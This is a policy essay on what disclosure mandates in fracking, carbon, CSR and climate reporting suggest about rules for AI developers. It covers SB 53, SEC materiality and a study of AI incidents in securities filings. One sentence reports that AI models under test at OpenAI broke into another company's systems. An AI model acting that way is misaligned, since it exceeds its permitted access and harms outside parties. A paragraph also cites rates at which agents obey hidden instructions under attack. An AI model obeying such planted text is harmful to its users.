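People who live beside a gas well can protest or call a reporter, even without shares in the company that drilled it or a contract to cancel. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, injects water and chemicals underground to release oil and gas, and leaves behind salty wastewater. Many US states have required operators to disclose details of their wells and the chemicals they use. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) examined levels of these salts in rivers and found that fracking-related contamination fell by 9–14% after the rules took effect. Another version of the paper puts the top of the range at 17%.

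Operators did not drill significantly less, so most of the gain came from cleaner practices, including fewer wastewater spills. The gain was greatest where local media and protest movements were strong. The researchers measured the condition of the rivers, which an operator cannot improve by changing the wording of its disclosures. An AI rule would be easier to evaluate if someone other than the developer could also observe the harm.

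A Chinese case complicates the argument for requiring figures. In 2008 China required companies in two stock-market indices, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen, to publish reports on corporate social responsibility (CSR), but it did not require them to state particular figures. *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) still found that the companies became less profitable and that pollution fell in the cities where the mandate affected the most business. Downar and colleagues identify the pollutants as wastewater and sulphur dioxide.

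HKUST's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019) explains that the reports gave government watchdogs and campaign groups a way to put pressure on companies. That may be why words were enough, since an official who can close a factory needs only a reason to visit, not a figure that is comparable across an industry. The evidence is incomplete, because a fall in a city's pollution does not show that the reporting companies' own factories caused it. Still, the result counts against any claim that only figures can change conduct.

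### When the harm moves

The EPA's programme exempts most plants that emit less than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, used this threshold to study American power plants between 2004 and 2018. Plants that had to report reduced their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7% relative to exempt plants. This result agrees with the other carbon studies.

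However, many power companies own both reporting and exempt plants. At these companies' exempt plants, emission rates rose by 25% to 56%, depending on the statistical model. Averaged over all their plants, the companies showed no improvement. Yang and colleagues write in the abstract of the journal version that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

This behaviour can also make the reporting plants look better than they are, if the comparison group includes exempt plants that the rule made dirtier. When Yang and colleagues removed exempt plants with reporting owners from the comparison, the estimated reduction fell from about 7% to 6.4%, so most of the reduction did occur at the reporting plants.

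The figures for the exempt plants are much less precise. They are based on about 400 observations, and only the 56% estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. There are also few companies to compare against, because in 93% of the company-level observations the company owned at least one reporting plant. Companies probably shifted emissions, but the amount is uncertain.

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found something similar in a separate study of the same programme. Companies under the rule improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to activity) more than other companies did, but they did not reduce their total emissions. A ratio for AI harm could also improve while total harm grows. If a developer halves the number of incidents per session and its users triple the number of sessions, total incidents rise by 50%.

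Companies may also neglect one kind of harm to improve the figures for another. Jiang, Kang and colleagues, in *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, studied Chinese companies that had to report what they did to reduce poverty. These companies spent more on fighting poverty but also polluted more, and the increase in pollution was concentrated in those that were short of money or faced fierce competition. Many AI developers are short of money and face fierce competition. If a rule made them report only the hours they spend testing models before release, some might move staff to testing from the team that watches for misuse after release.

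The more emissions a disclosure rule leaves out, the more a company can shift out of its reported total. Carbon accountants call a company's direct emissions Scope 1, those from the energy it buys Scope 2, and those of its suppliers and customers Scope 3. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that Scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times the other two combined. On that average, a rule limited to Scopes 1 and 2 covers only about 8% of the total. However, Tan, Luo and Su report in a 2026 conference paper, *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, that mandates in several countries reduced Scope 3 emissions too. They take this as a sign that companies did not just shift emissions to suppliers. Companies have to estimate much of their Scope 3 total, though, so it is less certain than the Scope 1 and 2 figures.

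An AI developer could move risk outside a disclosure rule more easily than a power company can move electricity generation. If the rule covers only public releases, the developer can keep a risky model for its own staff. If it covers only large models, the developer can give a smaller one access to the same dangerous tools. The developer might also license the model to a partner so that incidents appear in the partner's figures.

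### What the successful rules have in common

In most of these cases, companies had to report something countable in a common unit, so readers could compare sites. Someone who saw the figures could also put pressure on the worst performers. The Chinese rule had only this last feature, and the fracking rules revealed practices rather than pollution itself, so these features help predict where real effects are likely but are not strictly necessary. AI disclosure fits some of them much better than others.

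A useful count has to be large enough to change visibly from year to year. Factories emit carbon every day, and mine inspectors write many citations for each fatal accident. An AI catastrophe may never happen, or may happen only once, so a report of zero catastrophes would not show whether a developer was safe or just lucky. Even in ordinary tests, zero failures can be misleading. If an agent fails none of 200 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail 15,000 times a day. Developers could report warning signs instead, as mines report citations, but nobody yet knows which ones best predict a disaster.

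The lack of a common unit is a larger obstacle. Downar and colleagues remark that improvements in most social matters, such as labour practices, are hard to establish because nobody has agreed how to measure them. Carbon is an exception, partly because people can measure it physically and partly because scientists agreed on weights for converting methane and other gases into an equivalent quantity of carbon dioxide. Setting those weights took judgment as well as science. Nobody has agreed on comparable weights for AI, and it is hard to imagine what they would look like. They would have to specify, for example, how many leaked customer files equal one useful answer about nerve gas.

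Comparisons are less useful when they cover few companies. Tomar's study covered thousands of plants, many of them making the same product by similar methods, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Some of those companies also sell phones or advertising, and a single figure for the whole group could hide what its AI laboratory does. In the British study, companies with more sites, industries and foreign operations made smaller cuts. Figures for each model would help, as figures for each boiler did, and developers would probably object, as the manufacturers did.

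Timing matters too. As Yang and colleagues note, a 2013 study by Daniel Matisoff found no effect of earlier state reporting rules on power plants. Those programmes seldom required annual reports and often published the data long after collecting them. Even annual figures may come too late for AI models.

The last feature is someone able to react, and here AI developers are better placed than one might fear. Investors reacted to the mining reports, rival managers and perhaps the threat of new laws influenced the American factories, and protesters mattered near the gas wells. A rule can evidently work through different people in different industries. It may not need a stock market. Power plants belonging to listed companies cut their emission rates by about 10% and the rest by 6%, but a direct test did not find the difference statistically significant. This is weak evidence about private developers,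 and *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024), a study of a French law, notes that very little is known about how to design such mandates for private companies.

### Figures an AI developer could report

Serious incidents are the closest equivalent to injuries in a mine. Once a rule has defined them, a developer can count them, but the raw count punishes developers with many users and those who look hardest for trouble. Suppose two developers each check a random sample of the sessions in which people use their agents, and report the incidents they find in it (the figures are invented):

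| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 12 | 4 |
| Sessions in the year | 400m | 100m |
| Incidents found per 100m sessions | 3 | 4 |
| Sessions checked | 40m | 1m |
| Incidents found per 1m sessions checked | 0.3 | 4 |

B looks three times as safe as A by the raw count. Dividing by all sessions puts A slightly ahead, and dividing by the sessions each developer checked shows that B's agent causes incidents about thirteen times as often. The mining researchers avoided the same problem by counting citations per hour of inspection. A rule that requires only the first row would reward B for checking fewer sessions, so it should also require the total number of sessions and the number checked. Readers can also use the total to estimate the overall harm, about 120 incidents a year for A and 400 for B.

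Time and staff for testing before release can be reported in familiar units. If a developer reports that ten people tested a model for 30 days, or 300 person-days, readers can compare this with last year's figure or a rival's. But these figures measure only inputs. Careless testing and good testing can both take 300 person-days, and the Chinese poverty reports show that companies can raise the input they report while doing more harm elsewhere. Automation also makes person-days a worse measure every year, because a developer whose software runs most of the tests may need fewer of them to test more thoroughly. The number of calendar days between finishing a model and releasing it would be harder to distort in this way, and would show whether competition was reducing the time developers had to reconsider a release.

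The share of models that outsiders tested is easy to calculate once someone has decided what counts as a model and as a test. If a developer releases three powerful models and seven small ones, having outsiders test only the small ones gives a share of 70%, but leaves the public less safe than testing only the powerful ones, which gives 30%. Readers would learn more from a list of models showing how many days each outside team had and whether it could test the model without its safeguards. The list would have to include models that the developer uses only internally, or it would encourage the same shifting that Yang and colleagues found at the exempt power plants.

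Failure rates look more scientific than these figures but are harder to compare. The same agent might obey hidden instructions in 2% of tests when the attacker uses a published list of tricks and in 60% when a skilled team has a week to work on it. Two developers' rates are comparable only if their agents face the same attack with the same effort behind it. A rule would therefore need some public body to set the test and keep changing it, since developers can otherwise train their models to pass.

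The risks that worry people most, such as a model helping someone to kill thousands, have no agreed unit of measurement. A legislature could require developers to state a probability, but a figure such as "0.3%" would be a guess that looked like a measurement, and no reader could check it against the following year's events. The legislature can instead require counts of what a developer did about these risks, such as how many releases it delayed or cancelled on safety grounds. It has to require an explanation in words for the developer's reasons and the dangers it decided to accept.

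## Requiring narrative: what climate reporting produced

Companies have described climate risk in words for more than fifteen years, under rules that range from non-binding guidance to statutes with fines. This is the closest precedent for narrative disclosure about AI. Climate change and AI can both harm people who never deal with the company, and much of the danger from each lies in the future and can't yet be measured. Most of the resulting climate reporting has been vague, but two European studies found that companies and investors changed their conduct under rules that left them largely free to choose how to report.

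### From guidance to statute

In February 2010 the SEC published guidance on how its existing rules applied to climate change, without creating any new duty. The SEC told companies to consider new laws, international agreements, the indirect effects of regulation and market trends, and physical effects such as storms. Its Investor Advisory Committee proposed something similar for AI in 2025.

Companies disclosed little in response to the 2010 guidance. Each could decide that climate change was not material, and many that did mention it wrote a general paragraph about possible regulation. SEC staff seldom challenged them. When the SEC proposed a mandatory climate rule in 2022, one reason it gave was that existing disclosures were inconsistent.

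The most influential template came from industry. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The group's 2017 recommendations became a global benchmark for voluntary reporting and inspired mandatory rules around the world, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Horizon*. They consist of eleven disclosures in four categories: Governance, Strategy, Risk Management, and Metrics and Targets (*Evaluating TCFD Reporting*, 2023). A company can fill in Governance and Risk Management by describing its committees and procedures. For the other two, it has to work out how climate change would affect its business and state the figures it uses to track the problem.

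Britain turned the template into law. Since 2021 its financial regulator has required the top class of listed companies to follow the recommendations or explain why they have not, and since 2022 many large companies have had to include similar disclosures in their strategic reports. It is hard to tell what these rules changed, because British listed companies had already been publishing their emissions figures for years. According to *Bist du bereit für SB 261?*, a page by the carbon-accounting software seller Persefoni, Britain finalised new reporting rules for listed companies in September 2026.

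The European Union's Directive 2014/95 went beyond climate. It required large listed companies to publish an annual non-financial report on matters such as the environment, employees and human rights, starting with the 2017 financial year. The reports were largely narrative, and companies could choose their own reporting framework. The directive's successor, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), took effect in 2023 with detailed common standards. *Climate Disclosure Regimes Offer Insights for Future US Policy* (Dewey, 2026) explains that the CSRD uses "double materiality", under which a company reports both the risks it faces and its own effects on people and the environment.

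California's SB 261, a 2023 statute, is narrower. It requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $500m to publish a report every two years on the climate risks to their finances. It covers listed companies and also private ones, which the federal rule would have left out. The penalty for ignoring it is at most $50,000 a year, or 0.01% of revenue for the smallest company covered, according to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that challenged it in court.

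Like the materiality test, a duty modelled on the TCFD or SB 261 concerns what the hazard could do to the company. An AI developer could fulfil it without discussing the people its models harm.

### What the Californian reports contain

A court suspended California's SB 261 weeks before the first reports were due in January 2026, but the state invited companies to file anyway. Dewey examined the 145 reports on the state's docket by April. Roughly half came from companies that appeared to be reporting climate risks publicly for the first time, many of them private or fairly small. A narrative rule can therefore prompt new reporting even when nobody can enforce it. However, more than 4,000 companies fall under the state's climate disclosure laws, so fewer than 4% had responded.

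The text itself contained little that an investor could use. Nearly every company followed the TCFD format and named both physical risks, such as wildfire and flooding, and the risks of new policy and changing demand. But none quantified the possible financial impact or said that any of the risks was material, according to Dewey, and some explained their responses to the risks more fully than others.

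A slightly later count found a few exceptions. G&Institute's *G&A/ Ceres Research* (2026), a joint study by a sustainability consultancy and an advocacy group, analysed 154 reports filed by early May:

| Content | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Oversight of climate issues by the board | 92% |
| A figure for financial impact | 12% |
| A formal plan for moving to a low-carbon business | 12% |

The two organisations used an AI tool to extract the data and checked it by hand. Both favour more disclosure, so they have some incentive to find the minimum inadequate, but anyone can check the counts against public reports.

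The first row matters for the AI debate because the Californian reports suggest that a rule could get many more companies to disclose board oversight of AI, as the SEC's advisers wanted, without making the reports much more informative. This is because a company can assign a subject to a board committee in an afternoon, but needs much longer to work out what the hazard might cost.

These companies reported voluntarily, so their reports may differ from those a binding rule would produce. They were probably better prepared than the companies that did not report, but they also knew that nobody would punish a poor report.

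### How ClimateBERT measures cheap talk

People cannot read thousands of annual reports by the same standard, so Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke trained a language model called ClimateBERT to sort climate text into categories. They first used it to see which of the TCFD's recommendations companies followed. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) examined reports from 2015 to 2020 by 818 companies that had declared their support for the TCFD.

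Bingler and her colleagues concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk. According to *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of such studies, they found that announcing support did not lead a company to disclose more, and that the gaps were in Strategy and in Metrics and Targets. Companies therefore wrote most readily about the categories that matter least to an investor. The Californian reports follow the same pattern, describing many board committees but giving few figures. Bingler and her colleagues thought that only compulsory reporting would solve the problem, but their sample could not show whether compulsion works, because it consisted of companies that had chosen to sign up.

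Their second study measured how vague the promises were. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, applied the model to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large and medium-sized listed companies in rich countries. The method has three steps:

1. The model finds the paragraphs that concern climate.
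2. It keeps those that make a commitment or describe an action.
3. It labels each of these as specific or non-specific.

The cheap-talk score is the share of these paragraphs that are non-specific. "We aspire to lead the transition to a cleaner economy" counts as non-specific, while "We will cut emissions from our kilns by 30% between 2020 and 2030" counts as specific (both sentences are invented). If a report has 40 such paragraphs and 30 are non-specific, its score is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

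The working-paper version of *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) reported that climate initiatives in which investors engage directly with a company reduce cheap talk, while voluntary disclosure frameworks remain susceptible to it. Companies seem to give better answers when an investor asks the finance director specific questions, such as which kilns a plan covers and by what date, than when they fill in a template. But investors choose which companies to engage with and may prefer those that are ready to answer, so some of this difference may have existed before the engagement.

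Cheap talk also correlates with higher emissions and greater reputational risk, according to *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, a summary of the research. The vague wording is unlikely to have caused the emissions. A heavy emitter has more reason to reassure readers and less progress to report. *Detecting Greenwashing* notes that larger emitters tend to write more about climate and that cheap talk is associated with negative news coverage, which suggests that some companies use disclosure to manage controversy. Whatever the cause, readers have reason to look more closely at a company's emissions when its promises are vague, and no reason to trust it more because it writes a lot about climate.

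The score measures precision, and a precise statement can be false or trivial. A company could improve its score by describing how it replaced 400 light bulbs in its head office. If a regulator applied such a score to AI developers, they could improve theirs by filling pages with exact details of minor tests.

### Companies that acted under a narrative rule

The most direct evidence against dismissing narrative reporting comes from the EU's 2014 directive. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022) found in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* that companies covered by the directive increased their corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities as well as their reporting on social and environmental matters. They started increasing these activities before the directive took effect.

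An early response could mean that companies were preparing for the directive, or that the covered companies were already improving faster for other reasons. In the second case, comparing them with other companies would overstate the directive's effect. But the EU passed the directive in 2014 and the first reports covered 2017, so companies knew for about three years that they would have to publish something. A manager who expects to describe the company's policy on river pollution in 2018 has a reason to adopt one in 2015. American manufacturers and food companies also acted before their own disclosures were published.

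A bigger reservation concerns the kind of activity involved. Most research on the directive has relied on outside ratings of CSR, and raters get much of their information from companies' own publications. A company that starts to report an old recycling scheme may look as if it has just started recycling. CSR ratings also tend to give credit for policies and committees, which may never change what a company does. The study is therefore good evidence that companies did something before anyone could read their reports, but weaker evidence that pollution fell.

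### French investors and fossil fuels

A French study avoids that problem because it measures holdings of securities. In August 2015 France passed a law that required insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report each year on their exposure to climate risks, how they contributed to climate goals, and the estimated carbon footprint of their investments. The law applied from January 2016 on a "comply or explain" basis, so an investor could omit an item if it gave a reason. Each investor could also choose its own methods.

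*Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) measured these investors' holdings of shares and bonds in fossil fuel companies. It did not rely on what investors said about themselves, because it used a confidential database of the euro area's central banks that records holdings of each security by investor type and country. The data ran from late 2013 to September 2019.

Their method extends difference-in-differences by one more comparison. The following example uses invented changes in the fossil holdings of each group, in euros for every €100 held before the law:

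| | Investors | Banks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | −30 | +5 | −35 |
| Other euro countries | +10 | +5 | +5 |

Comparing French investors with French banks removes anything that affected all French finance, such as the excitement around the Paris climate conference in December 2015. It doesn't remove any divergence between investors and banks that was happening everywhere, which in this example was 5. Subtracting that 5 from the French difference of −35 gives an effect of −40.

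Mésonnier and Nguyen estimated that French investors' fossil fuel holdings fell by 39% relative to what would have happened without the law. (The coefficient was −0.496 in logarithms, and e^−0.496 is about 0.61.) These investors had about €71bn in fossil fuel companies at the end of 2015, so the cut comes to about €28bn. Before the law, their holdings and those of the comparison group had moved together. After a transitional first year, the effect stayed roughly constant until the data ended. It held when the researchers removed changes in share prices and when they dropped each of the largest countries in turn.

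The cut was about twice as large for coal and unconventional fuels such as shale gas as for ordinary oil and gas. Less encouragingly, investors cut their holdings of companies outside the euro area 3.5 times as much as those of companies inside it. They may have cut the holdings that mattered least to them, or those that French campaigners and politicians were least likely to defend.

Pressure on French investors but not French banks would still inflate the estimate, and campaigners were watching fund managers closely in those years, partly because of the same law. A more serious limit is that selling a share transfers it to somebody else. If enough investors sell, a coal company may find it harder to raise money, but the study did not measure whether any coal company dug up less coal. The 39% is a real change in the conduct of the companies under the rule, but its effect on the harm the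 rule was supposed to reduce is unknown.

The quality of the reports hardly seems to explain the result. Mésonnier and Nguyen note that French authorities found only half of the 48 largest institutions had published at least some information on every required subject. Hilke, Hubert and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Taking climate-related disclosure to the next level* that the first three years had "yielded mixed results". Mésonnier and Nguyen concluded that "even loosely defined carbon reporting standards may be enough" to affect investment decisions.

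### Why vague reports and real changes can coexist

The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. ClimateBERT scores what companies write, while Fiechter and his colleagues, and Mésonnier and Nguyen, looked at what companies did. If French investors could cut their fossil holdings while half of the biggest ones left sections of the report blank, then poor disclosures do not prove that nothing changed. Good disclosures do not prove that behavior changed either, so grading disclosures alone cannot show whether an AI disclosure rule is working.

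Compulsion probably explains some of the rest. The companies in the 2022 ClimateBERT study had volunteered to support the TCFD, which required almost nothing of them. European companies and French investors had no choice. They also had reason to expect the law to tighten if they did badly, and it later tightened in both places. The early response to the EU directive makes more sense if managers were preparing for a decade of increasing regulation, not just one report.

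The difficulty of acting also matters. A fund manager can sell shares in a foreign coal company within days and often buy something just as profitable, while a cement maker may have to rebuild a kiln to cut its emissions. French investors made the largest cuts where selling was probably easiest, so a loose rule may be enough to produce changes that are easy and visible. For an AI developer, those would include appointing a safety officer or withdrawing a little-used product. Delaying a major release while rivals go ahead would be harder, more like rebuilding a kiln than selling shares.

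The French rule was also not purely narrative, because it required investors to report a carbon footprint. They could choose how to calculate it, but everyone knew that selling coal shares would lower it. A developer told to "describe your approach to catastrophic risk" has no equally obvious way to improve its answer the next year.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

In March 2024 the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule that would have made listed companies describe their climate risks and some larger ones report emissions. Opponents sued at once, the SEC paused the rule, and it has never taken effect. Baker Tilly's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported in June that the agency had proposed to abolish it. State financial officers who welcomed the proposal cited estimated savings for companies of more than $7.9bn (West Kentucky Star, *Financial officers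 applaud climate rule rescission*, 2026). Chemnick's *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (2026) reported the managers' objection that the rule would provide information they cannot always get elsewhere. The SEC appears not to have held a final vote by early December.

The EU has kept the CSRD but narrowed it. A February 2026 directive limits it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450m in net turnover. Dewey notes that companies that had not yet begun reporting also got two more years to start.

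Besides SB 261, California passed SB 253, which requires companies with revenue above $1bn to report their emissions. On 9 November 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a challenge by business groups. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that the requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and all of SB 261 were likely unconstitutional.

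The court relied on free speech law, which lets American governments compel factual commercial statements more readily than opinions. The judges treated a company's own emissions as facts that work "like product warnings in capital markets". But SB 261 requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court saw these predictions and judgments as subjective and value-laden, on a politically contested subject.

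Evidence of effects also mattered to the court, which credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, in line with the British and American carbon studies. California had not shown that SB 261 would reduce emissions, and the judges thought the state could regulate them directly instead.

The ruling is preliminary and does not mention AI, but it poses a problem for states that want AI developers to explain their risks. The risks that most need explaining in words are those without an agreed figure, and a duty to predict them looks much like SB 261. A duty to report which tests a developer ran, and the results, looks more like a company's duty to report its own emissions. Incidents at customers' businesses might fall in between. Federal risk factors also contain predictions, but they are more closely connected to the sale of securities, so the same reasoning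 may not apply to them.

The first SB 253 reports were due on 10 November, the day after the ruling, and no count of them appears to be public yet. The requirement to report figures could still be struck down with the rest of the law, because the court sent the case back to a trial judge to decide whether the unconstitutional part can be separated from it. Either side may also seek further review.

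### What repeal and delay do to investment

A company deciding whether to prepare for a disclosure rule has to guess whether the rule will survive. Suppose a system for collecting the required data costs $3m to build and would save the company $5m in rushed work and penalties if the rule survives, but would be worthless if it doesn't (the figures are invented). Building the system makes sense if the rule has more than a 60% chance (3 ÷ 5) of surviving.

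If a court were due to settle the matter in a year, the company could wait and build the system then for $3.5m, with the same saving. If the rule has a 70% chance of surviving, building now has an expected gain of 0.7 × $5m − $3m = $0.5m. Waiting has an expected gain of 0.7 × ($5m − $3.5m) = $1.05m, because the company spends nothing if the court strikes the rule down. Building now is better only if the rule's chance of surviving exceeds about 86%. So even a company that expects the rule to survive may reasonably do nothing until the litigation ends.

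A company can write a narrative report in a few weeks and loses little if the rule is later removed. Uncertainty about whether a rule will last therefore discourages spending on measurement and safeguards more than it discourages writing, which may be one reason the early Californian reports contain so few figures. It also weakens the best evidence for narrative rules, the early response to the EU directive, because managers will not act years ahead of a duty they expect a court or a new government to remove.

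Repeal may well also discourage companies from preparing early for the next rule. When the EU gave two more years to companies that had not started reporting, some that had prepared early had already paid for systems they no longer needed.

Some investment in disclosure survives the repeal of a law because others still want the information. A multinational that needs climate data for European regulators or its own lenders will keep collecting it whatever happens to California's rules. Similarly, an AI developer that sells in several countries would keep collecting risk information after one of them repealed its disclosure law, provided the others required roughly the same facts.

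## Deciding which companies, risks and incidents the rule covers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had no duty to tell investors in a public filing because its shares are not listed, and California officials later said it had no duty to report the event under the state's AI law either. A disclosure rule produces no report when the developer is outside its scope or the event is below its threshold, however carefully the rule specifies what a report should contain.

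### Listed and private developers

American securities rules have covered Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon for years, but until recently they did not cover the leading specialist AI developers. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued it at $1.5tn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes it as the first major AI lab to go public. SpaceX had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and by then it owned the AI developer xAI, which it had bought earlier in the year.

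OpenAI is the most important American developer still outside the rule. In June it filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The draft prospectus is confidential, and Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reported that the company had not decided on timing. OpenAI does not appear to have listed by early December.

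Coverage therefore depends on how a developer raises money. Anthropic has to publish its risk factors because it sought $81bn from the public, not because of anything about its models. The SEC's anti-fraud rules also apply to private companies, but a company can comply with them by saying nothing.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, blame the 2012 JOBS Act for letting large companies stay private. A company must register with the SEC once it has enough shareholders. The act raised the threshold from 500 shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited" (wealthy or high-earning) investors. Employees paid in shares no longer count, and a shell company through which many people invest together counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind each shell company, narrowing the exemption for employees, and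 making a company register once it has raised, for example, $1bn privately. This would cover the big private AI developers and many private companies that have nothing to do with AI.

California's SB 53, the 2025 statute on frontier AI, applies whether or not a developer is publicly listed. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires incident reports from anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply if the developer and its affiliates also have revenue above $500m. These tests cover both OpenAI and Anthropic. They are also crude, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. To address this, the statute requires a state department to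 review the definitions of covered models and developers every year.

Even among listed companies, the largest have to disclose the least under securities rules, because whether a loss must be disclosed depends partly on its size relative to the company. A $300m loss is 6% of the value of a $5bn company, and its investors would certainly want to know about it. The same loss is 0.02% of the value of a $1.5tn company. If the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal on company size, Anthropic will also count as a non-accelerated filer, with lighter duties, until late 2031.

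### Harm to investors and harm to the public

Materiality also affects which harms companies report. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to steal $2bn from people who have never dealt with the company (the figures are invented). If the developer is worth $1.5tn and expects to pay a tenth of the loss in lawsuits, the cost is about 0.013% of its value. Unless it also expects to lose customers or face new regulation, it could reasonably decide that the theft is immaterial.

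Strauss and his colleagues still want to keep the materiality test. They argue that courts, boards and investors already understand it, and that it depends on how AI affects a business, which is easier to establish than what a model might be able to do. Other good arguments support the test. The SEC's staff know how to judge whether investors would care about a loss, but they have no special ability to judge whether a laboratory's containment failure was serious. "Harm to the public" could also mean anything from a lethal weapon to a badly written school essay, and companies unsure what counted would probably add more general warnings. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's climate laws, a state that compels companies to discuss a contested social harm also risks losing in court.

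The case for adding a public-harm test is that shareholders' losses are limited and the public's are not, so the gap between them is widest when the harm is worst. A developer also loses no money from harm that nobody can trace to a particular model, or from a near-disaster, although a near-disaster may be the most useful warning anyone gets.

Congress has already applied a public-harm test to securities filings by requiring mine operators to list their safety citations and deaths, whether or not investors would consider them material. Injuries fell after the rule took effect. The SEC did not need expertise in mining, because Congress specified which events to report and another agency's inspectors wrote the citations. Doubts about the SEC's competence are therefore a reason for another body to define and check the events, but they don't settle whether companies should report them to investors.

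SB 53 shows that a legislature can define public harm fairly precisely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in property damage, regardless of the effect on the company's own finances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill explicitly excluded a fall in share value from property damage, but the enacted definition omits this exclusion.

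A sensible approach would keep materiality as the test for risk factors and create a separate duty to report public harm to an agency that understands such harm. The Future Society, a nonprofit, has proposed a national database to which companies could report AI incidents, much as the federal government already tracks failures of aircraft and medical devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Developers could then include a few of the resulting incident counts in their annual reports, where investors would be more likely to see them.

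### What 307 incidents left in the filings

Until recently nobody had measured how often AI failures reach securities filings under the existing test. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took the 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. They kept the 307 in which the organisation that developed or used the AI was a domestic company listed in the US, or belonged to one. These involved 21 companies, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the incidents.

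For each incident, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's 8-Ks, 10-Ks and 10-Qs from the following twelve months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found. They fixed the categories and the main analysis in advance, which reduces the risk that they chose definitions that gave a striking result.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
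| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language often related only loosely to the event. It matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. For example, if a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, a paragraph about chatbots and copyright would match the technology but not the harm.

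One annual report covers every incident a company had that year, so the figure of 278 is not a count of separate decisions to be vague. The same few paragraphs in Alphabet's reports may account for dozens of its 86 incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not check whether companies wrote the general language before or after the incidents.

The small number of real disclosures depends partly on judgement. A second person independently coded 68 of the incidents, including all seven for which the first coding had found a disclosure of the event or its legal consequences. The two codings agreed in 85% of cases but differed on all three incidents in the table's second row. The second coder thought one filing identified the incident, another contained only general language, and the third contained nothing related. Chincholikar and Chawla reviewed the three cases and moved one, about General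 Motors' OnStar Smart Driver, into the first row. They put the total between five and seven, since it would be five if the other two filings contained only general language.

They may also have missed some disclosures. To check, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had coded as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7.2%, which would mean roughly 22 more disclosures among the 300. Even then, fewer than one incident in ten would have been recognisable in the filings.

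The incidents that appeared in the filings mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304m for winding down a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478m restructuring adjustment for its Cruise self-driving unit. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI. The filings also identified none of the 58 incidents in which the company had developed the system but someone else was using it, compared with 7 of the 249 in which the company used the system itself. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the costs of an accident fall mainly on whoever was using the AI.

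None of this proves that a company broke the law. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents, and many of these events may have been immaterial to companies as large as Alphabet. Some had already been widely reported, and companies may have discussed others on earnings calls or their websites, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not check. In 22 cases, the company had only hosted someone else's AI or had a weaker connection to the event.

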